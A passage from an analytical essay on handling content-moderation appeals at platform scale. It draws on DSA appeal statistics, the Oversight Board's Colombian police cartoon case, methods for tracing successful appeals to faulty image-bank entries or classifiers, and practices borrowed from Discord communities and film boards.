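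Agreement with the decision mattered more than any of this. Each step towards agreement raised the score by about 1.9 points, slightly more than the gap between the expert panel and the algorithm. No decision-maker is therefore likely to satisfy everyone about posts that divide the public. However, the participants were bystanders, and someone who has just lost an account may care more about who made the decision.

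The experiment measured only perceived legitimacy. Participants read a short description of each decision-maker and never saw it work. On these results, Facebook could raise an algorithm's score by nearly two points just by calling it an expert panel, although users would have no better reason to accept its decisions.

More recent research suggests what would make these decisions deserve acceptance. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) links users' negative views of moderation to inconsistent decisions as well as to automation itself. In workshops for *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), 33 people who work on moderation in companies and civil society agreed that it should be principled, consistent, contextual, proactive, transparent and accountable. Blackwell argues that companies fall short because they put growth and new technology ahead of safety. The participants know the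 work well, but as professionals they may give too little weight to what users want.

Researchers could bring the two kinds of legitimacy closer together by telling participants how long a reviewer spends on a post, what the reviewer sees and how often the decisions are wrong, and then asking the same questions again. The most useful answers would come from people who disagreed with the decision. If they accepted it before learning these facts but not afterwards, the platform had not earned their trust.

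## Which safeguards still work at millions of decisions

The time a reviewer can spend on a case depends on how many others are waiting. Between the date the Digital Services Act (DSA) began to apply and February 2026, EU users made 165 million appeals directly to platforms, and almost 50 million succeeded, according to the European Commission. The DSA began to apply in August 2023 for the largest platforms and in February 2024 for the others, according to the Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms*.

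### The hours needed to review every appeal

Suppose a person reviewed each of these appeals, and each reviewer worked 1,600 hours a year for two years.

| Time for each appeal | Total hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 458,000 | 140 |
| 3 minutes | 8.25 million | 2,600 |
| 2 hours | 330 million | 103,000 |

The platforms can't give every appeal the attention a film board gives a film. Blackwell cites an estimate that just over 100,000 people work in trust and safety worldwide, in all roles. If one examiner spent two hours on each appeal, about the time needed to watch a film, the platforms would need roughly all of those people for EU appeals alone. They would need twice as many if they used two examiners per case, as the BBFC does for cinema films.

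Most posts are much shorter than a film, so a person can usually read a whole post, the rule and the user's explanation in three minutes. Contract moderators now typically judge hundreds of items a day, spending only seconds on each, so three minutes would be a big improvement. It would also be affordable. At that pace, 2,600 reviewers would cover every platform in the EU, and Meta alone reports 40,000 people working on safety and security. The number of appeals is therefore a weak reason for refusing one that nobody has read.

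The worldwide workload is much larger. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals under its hate speech rules alone, according to the Oversight Board. Reviewing them at three minutes each would have occupied about 2,600 people for the month, the same number needed to review all the EU appeals.

Reviewers can spend more time on serious cases than on others. Suppose the platforms gave an hour to each of the most serious 1% of EU appeals, such as those over closed accounts. That is 20 times as long as each would get if all appeals got equal time. With the same 8.25 million hours, the platforms could still spend almost two and a half minutes on each of the other appeals, about 35 seconds less than under an equal split.

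Requiring a person to approve every removal in advance would be much harder. Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022), a blog post by Cory Doctorow, reports that Facebook removed 933 million pieces of content in 2021. Spending three minutes on each would have taken about 29,000 full-time reviewers, who would also have had to look at many harmless posts to find the bad ones. Threats and scams would have stayed up while they waited for review.

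The share of successful appeals varies between reports. A Commission spokesperson said that users challenged 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta in the second half of 2024 and won 35% of the time, according to PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*. Maynard, in *DSA appeals*, adds up the platforms' own filings for the second half of 2025 and finds that about four in ten appeals succeeded. The figures cover different companies, and platforms define a complaint differently, so the higher share doesn't show that moderation got worse.

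### Should regulators judge the system or the single case?

Even if platforms had enough reviewers, appeals might be the wrong thing to improve. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek, in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), argues that regulators wrongly picture moderation as a series of small court cases. They then give users more and more rights to a hearing, which she calls "accountability theatre". Her argument runs roughly as follows:

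1. A platform that makes millions of decisions will always make mistakes, and it has to choose which kind it prefers.
2. The choices that matter most come before anyone reviews a particular post.
3. The people who appeal don't represent everyone whom moderation affects.
4. Correcting one decision seldom corrects whatever caused the mistake.
5. Regulators should therefore supervise how platforms design and run their systems, instead of relying on individual appeals.

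Mistakes are unavoidable. Douek's *Governing Online Speech* (2021) argues that the useful questions are what error rate is reasonable and which errors are preferable. Early in the pandemic, for instance, Facebook's ban on mask advertisements also led it to remove posts by volunteers who were sewing masks. A looser rule would have spared the volunteers but let through more advertisements, possibly for counterfeit masks. A company that knowingly chooses a rule that will remove some harmless posts owes the people who posted them a quick way to appeal and get them restored.

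Douek's claim about earlier choices is the most convincing. In an interview for Hendrix's *The Sunday Show* (2022), she gives the example of the Russian influence campaign around the 2016 US election, which posted things like brightly coloured pictures of Bernie Sanders. A reviewer who saw only one picture would have no reason to remove it, because the problem was that the accounts were secretly working together. The EU now publishes platforms' reasons for their moderation decisions in a database, but millions of separate reasons similarly don't show where a company set its classifier's threshold or which posts it chose to show to fewer people.

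Douek cites an early Oversight Board report showing that the Board had received 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts Meta had removed as from people who wanted someone else's post taken down. Facebook was surely not 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. At Appeals Centre Europe, by contrast, most content decisions concern posts that platforms left up, partly because campaign groups bring so many of those cases. Letting groups complain can therefore correct some of the imbalance, but it won't produce a representative sample.

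According to Pluralistic's summary, Douek wants platforms to separate the staff who enforce the rules from those who work on growth or lobbying. Platforms would publish a plan each year for enforcing their rules and guarding against failures, and would disclose where their errors are concentrated. She would keep a kind of appeal that examines all decisions in one category that went against users over a certain period.

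Kate Klonick's *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) accepts that moderation is a system and that individual remedies often come too late and offer too little. Klonick objects to presenting the two approaches as alternatives. Individual decisions are part of the system, so a theory of the whole can't leave them out, and dismissing them could deprive users of protections that advocates fought hard to get. She also doubts that annual plans would avoid the problem of theatre, citing research on factories in which closer observation led workers to hide what they were doing. She thinks letting a government agency enforce a standard as vague as "quality" on people's speech is dangerous.

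There is also a simpler reason to keep individual appeals. If a platform cut its wrongful account closures from 10,000 a year to 1,000, that would be an excellent result, but those 1,000 people would still need their accounts back. A low error rate at Meta would not have reconnected Duncan Edmonstone with his cancer support groups.

Douek's best argument is that appeals may not justify their expense. She doubts that anyone gains much from disputing a decision about a Facebook post six months later, when people have lost interest in it. She is probably right about a comment on a football match, but not about an account that someone uses to store photographs or reach customers. The appeal process should be more thorough when the person has more to lose.

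The DSA gives users individual rights and also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their moderation systems create. In *Procedural fetishism in the Digital Services Act*, Griffin (2025) expects the individual rights to have little practical effect, especially for less privileged users, and argues that reviewing single decisions can't address the biases behind them. For *Rights without reach* (2025), HateAid followed 134 internal complaints and 50 out-of-court proceedings on five large platforms. It warns that without clear standards and consistent supervision, the law may fail to protect victims of online abuse. Both criticisms are serious, but a platform can make individual appeals much more useful by investigating what caused the mistakes they reveal.

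### How one cartoon kept disappearing

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon in a comment. The cartoon resembled the national police crest but showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains that a reviewer had mistakenly added the picture to a bank of images linked to criminal organisations. Facebook users had viewed the comment three times, and nobody had reported it.

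The user appealed. Meta refused, but now said that the cartoon broke a different rule, the one against inciting violence. Both decisions were wrong.

The software had also removed the cartoon when other people posted it. Of the 215 who appealed, 210 won. Each successful appeal restored one copy, while the picture stayed in the bank and the software kept removing others. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later the picture was still in the bank. Meta acted only after the Oversight Board selected the case. It then restored the remaining copies and cancelled the penalties it had imposed on the users. Meta didn't allow the Board to publish the total number of removals.

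Meta's reviewers decided almost all of the 215 appeals correctly, but this did very little to stop the error. The Board could hear the case only because Meta had refused this user's appeal. If the reviewers had correctly granted all 215, nobody would have had a removal left to appeal to the Board, and the picture might have stayed in the bank for much longer.

Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an image is added to this type of bank. That evidently didn't prevent the mistake, so the company also needed a dependable way to remove images.

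### Tracing a successful appeal to its cause

To do this, a platform has to treat a successful appeal as possible evidence against whatever caused the removal. The process has five steps:

1. When the software removes a post, it records the cause, such as the bank entry, or the version of the classifier and its threshold.
2. When a user wins an appeal, the platform links the result to that cause.
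3. After a few successful appeals against the same bank entry, the software stops using the entry until a person has checked it.
4. If the entry is wrong, the reviewer deletes it and marks the image as harmless so that other systems leave it alone.
5. The platform restores every copy, cancels the penalties and tells the users, including those who never appealed.

Cancelling penalties matters even if nobody wants to read the old post any more. Platforms can close an account after several violations, so a forgotten mistake may count against someone years later.

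Suppose a bad bank entry removes 100 posts a day, and 2% of the affected users appeal the same day and win. Without tracing, the software removes 3,000 posts in a month and the platform restores 60. If three successful appeals pause the entry, the removals stop on the second day, after at most 200 posts, and the platform can restore them all.

Meta has built some of this. Its response to the case, last updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that pauses banked content after a small number of successful appeals, and "ignore" banks for harmless images. For some established banks, staff pull out items with many appeals within 48 hours. But different teams run the banks, and not all of them had these tools at the time.

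Meta's circuit breaker also uses the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals, which makes it harder to abuse. If supporters of a terrorist group filed 10,000 appeals over a genuine propaganda video and reviewers wrongly granted 2% of them, the video would have 200 successful appeals, nearly as many as the Colombian cartoon had. A circuit breaker that only counted successes would pause both entries, but one that used the ratio would distinguish the video's 2% success rate from the cartoon's 98%.

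The Oversight Board also asked Meta to publish how often its banks contain mistakes. Meta declined, saying the figures could mislead because a later step may correct an earlier error. That reason is weak in the Colombian case, where the later step corrected the error 210 times while the bank kept repeating it. A figure for the whole system could have hidden the problem.

Restoring every copy isn't always right. The cartoon was harmless wherever it appeared, but a terrorist group's flag may appear in both a news report and a recruitment post. A successful appeal by the news organisation shouldn't restore the recruitment post. Under the Oversight Board's charter, which makes this distinction, Meta should consider applying a ruling to identical content "with parallel context". When the meaning depends on the caption, somebody has to recheck the copies, or at least a sample of them.

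Errors by a classifier are harder to trace because there is no single entry to delete. The platform can instead group successful appeals by subject, language and wording. If many concern breast cancer, it can correct the classifier, run the new version on earlier removals and check a sample of the posts the new version would restore. It should also correct the labels on these posts in its training data.

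### Appeals decided by software

Tracing depends on reviewers recognising a valid appeal, and sometimes the reviewer is a machine. Meta's software rejected the appeal over the Gaza strike video based only on a classifier score. In the Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), a user reported a sexualised AI-generated image resembling an Indian public figure. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours because nobody had reviewed it, then automatically closed the user's appeal, so neither received a review.

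A second model at least examines the post, but its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose users file 1,000 appeals, 300 of them over wrongful removals. A second model whose errors are unrelated to the first one's judges 90% of the cases correctly, so it would reverse about 270 of the wrongful removals. A model trained on the same data as the first repeats its mistake in 200 of those 300 cases and judges 90% of the remaining cases correctly, so it would reverse only about 90.

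| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrongful removals corrected** | 270 of 300 | 90 of 300 |
| **Correct removals wrongly reversed** | 70 of 700 | 70 of 700 |
| **Appeals granted** | 34% | 16% |

The model with shared errors leaves 210 people without a remedy instead of 30, although its lower rate of successful appeals would look better in the company's statistics.

The company could buy the second model from a different supplier, which might help, but *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* found that different models mostly made the same decisions about the same posts. When two models agree, they may both be right or may have learned the same mistake. The company can find out which by testing them on cases that people have already settled.

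Giving the second reviewer new information is more promising. In February 2024, eight out of ten people who appealed to Meta over hate speech used a new option to explain their post. One in five of them said they wanted to raise awareness, and one in three said they were joking. Such an explanation gives a second model information the first didn't have. The second model still has to check the explanation against the post, since people who make real threats can also say they were joking.

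The DSA bans purely automated answers to complaints, but an employee could quickly confirm most of a model's recommendations to grant an appeal, because the platform can remove a harmless-looking post again if the model was wrong. Threats and intimate images would need a closer look. In the EU figures, about 115 million refused appeals would remain. Spending three minutes on each would take 5.8 million hours, so the platforms would save at most 30% of the work.

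Meta says its new AI tools make fewer mistakes than its human staff, but that claim is about moderation in general. Appeals contain a much higher share of cases that the software has already got wrong, so the general figure doesn't show how well the tools would decide them. To test this, a company could give the same random selection of appeals to the model and to experienced reviewers who can't see its answers. It should report wrongful refusals and wrongful restorations separately for each language, because an average dominated by English could hide the fact that a model refuses nearly every valid appeal in Slovak.

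### How Discord communities handle appeals

Some online communities run their own appeals and spend much more time on them. *Mapping Community Appeals Systems* (Lee, Doan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 moderators from Discord, a chat service divided into communities called servers. Each helped run at least one server with more than 1,000 members.

A banned member usually fills in a form that asks why the moderators imposed the ban and why they should lift it. The moderators then use a bot's records to find the offending message, the conversation around it and the member's history. They often ask the member further questions. In most of the servers, a group compares the case with earlier ones and decides, sometimes by vote. An administrator settles disagreements. Some servers exclude the moderator who imposed the ban because, as one participant said, moderators often don't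 like to reverse their own decisions.

Platforms use appeals mostly to correct errors, while these communities use them mainly to decide whether someone deserves a second chance. They look for remorse and tend to trust long appeals more than short ones. Some reject any appeal that arrives within about two weeks of the ban, and one moderator said that people who appeal right away essentially never succeed. A waiting period may work for a teenager who needs to calm down, but it is terrible for someone banned by mistake, who has every reason to appeal immediately and nothing to apologise for. Another moderator refused to enforce one for this reason.

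Lee and colleagues heard only from moderators, so they can't show whether the people who appealed thought the process was fair. The moderators described the work as demanding and said some users harassed them. A server's moderators may accept that burden because they want to keep its members. A server's decisions also do less damage than a platform's, since a person banned from one server can still use the rest of Discord.

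Platforms could still borrow several of these practices. They could bar the person or model that made the original decision from deciding the appeal. They could also let a reviewer ask one question before refusing. Asking "Were you quoting someone?" would probably have saved Francie Latour's post about the man who insulted her sons.

A platform could also offer two appeal forms, one for users who say they broke no rule and another for users who admit they did and want a second chance. Nobody would then have to fake remorse to get a mistake corrected. The company would have a more accurate count of its errors, because it would no longer count second chances among them.

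Platforms could leave more of the minor disputes to communities, whose moderators know the members and the local jokes. They couldn't do this for credible threats, or in a group whose members joined to harass somebody. Lee and colleagues also cite a concern that laws such as the DSA push platforms towards procedures that are easy to audit but insensitive to context. A regulator should therefore judge a community by whether it corrects its mistakes, and not require every server to follow the same procedure.

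### Audits, rulings and public consultation

Random audits suit large systems particularly well, because the necessary sample hardly grows with the number of decisions. If about 10% of removals are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 will normally give an estimate within two percentage points, whether the platform made 100,000 removals or 100 million. But to check ten rules in each of 20 languages with samples of the same size, auditors would need 200,000 cases. At half an hour each, that would take about 63 people a year.

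An audit doesn't improve anything by itself, though. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where staff checked a random 5–10% of draft decisions with no appreciable effect on how often cases later came back for another decision. A platform needs to let its auditors pause a bank entry or withdraw a classifier, and it should publish what happened after each serious finding.

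An auditor's power to set aside decisions has to cover many of them at once. Australian officials revoke a classification tool's ratings one at a time, which is manageable for a few thousand games. But if a faulty model has removed a million posts, the auditor should be able to set aside all the removals caused by the same fault together.

An independent panel can also have a wide effect if the platform applies its rulings to more than the post in question. Appeals Centre Europe received about 24,000 disputes in a year, roughly one for every 3,400 appeals that users made to platforms, so it can't replace the platforms' own reviewers. But one Oversight Board case, about a Colombian cartoon, led Meta to restore every copy. Panels should therefore look for cases that reveal a repeated error, while still taking some cases where an individual has suffered a serious loss.

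Earlier rulings can make a large system more consistent, but only if reviewers can question them. CARA's Appeals Board treats an earlier film's rating as evidence and may decide that the films aren't comparable. A matching bank automatically applies an earlier ruling to every copy of the same content, so one mistaken ruling affects them all. Each entry in the bank should include the reason for the ruling and a date for its next review.

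Public consultation is easier to transfer, because its cost depends on how many people take part, not on how many decisions follow. A platform could ask 12,000 people in a country about its rules, as the BBFC did, even if it then applied those rules to billions of posts. It wouldn't need to wait for a new law, since platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the EU under their own terms in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission. Platforms would need to consult separately in different countries, and more often than every four or five years where slang or politics changes quickly.

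### Which safeguards carry over

The verdicts below are for a large platform that makes most of its decisions by software.

| Safeguard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Written reasons** | Carries over if changed | Software can send a reason with every decision, but the platform must also record the bank entry or model that caused it. A generated explanation may not be the real one. |
| **No removal before review** | Fails | People can't approve hundreds of millions of removals in advance, and threats would stay up while they tried. |
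| **Whole-work review** | Carries over if changed | A reviewer can read a short post and its context in a few minutes. Only the most serious cases can get an hour. |
| **Independent panel** | Carries over if changed | A panel can hear only a tiny share of disputes, so the platform must apply its rulings to other copies and correct the cause. |
| **Random audit** | Carries over | A sample of 1,000 is about as informative for 100 million decisions as for 100,000. |
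| **Revocation power** | Carries over if changed | An overseer must be able to set aside every decision that came from the same fault, not just one at a time. |
| **Periodic public consultation** | Carries over | The number of decisions doesn't affect the cost of asking people about the rules. |
| **Precedent** | Carries over if changed | Software copies bad rulings as readily as good ones, so successful appeals must be able to pause them. |
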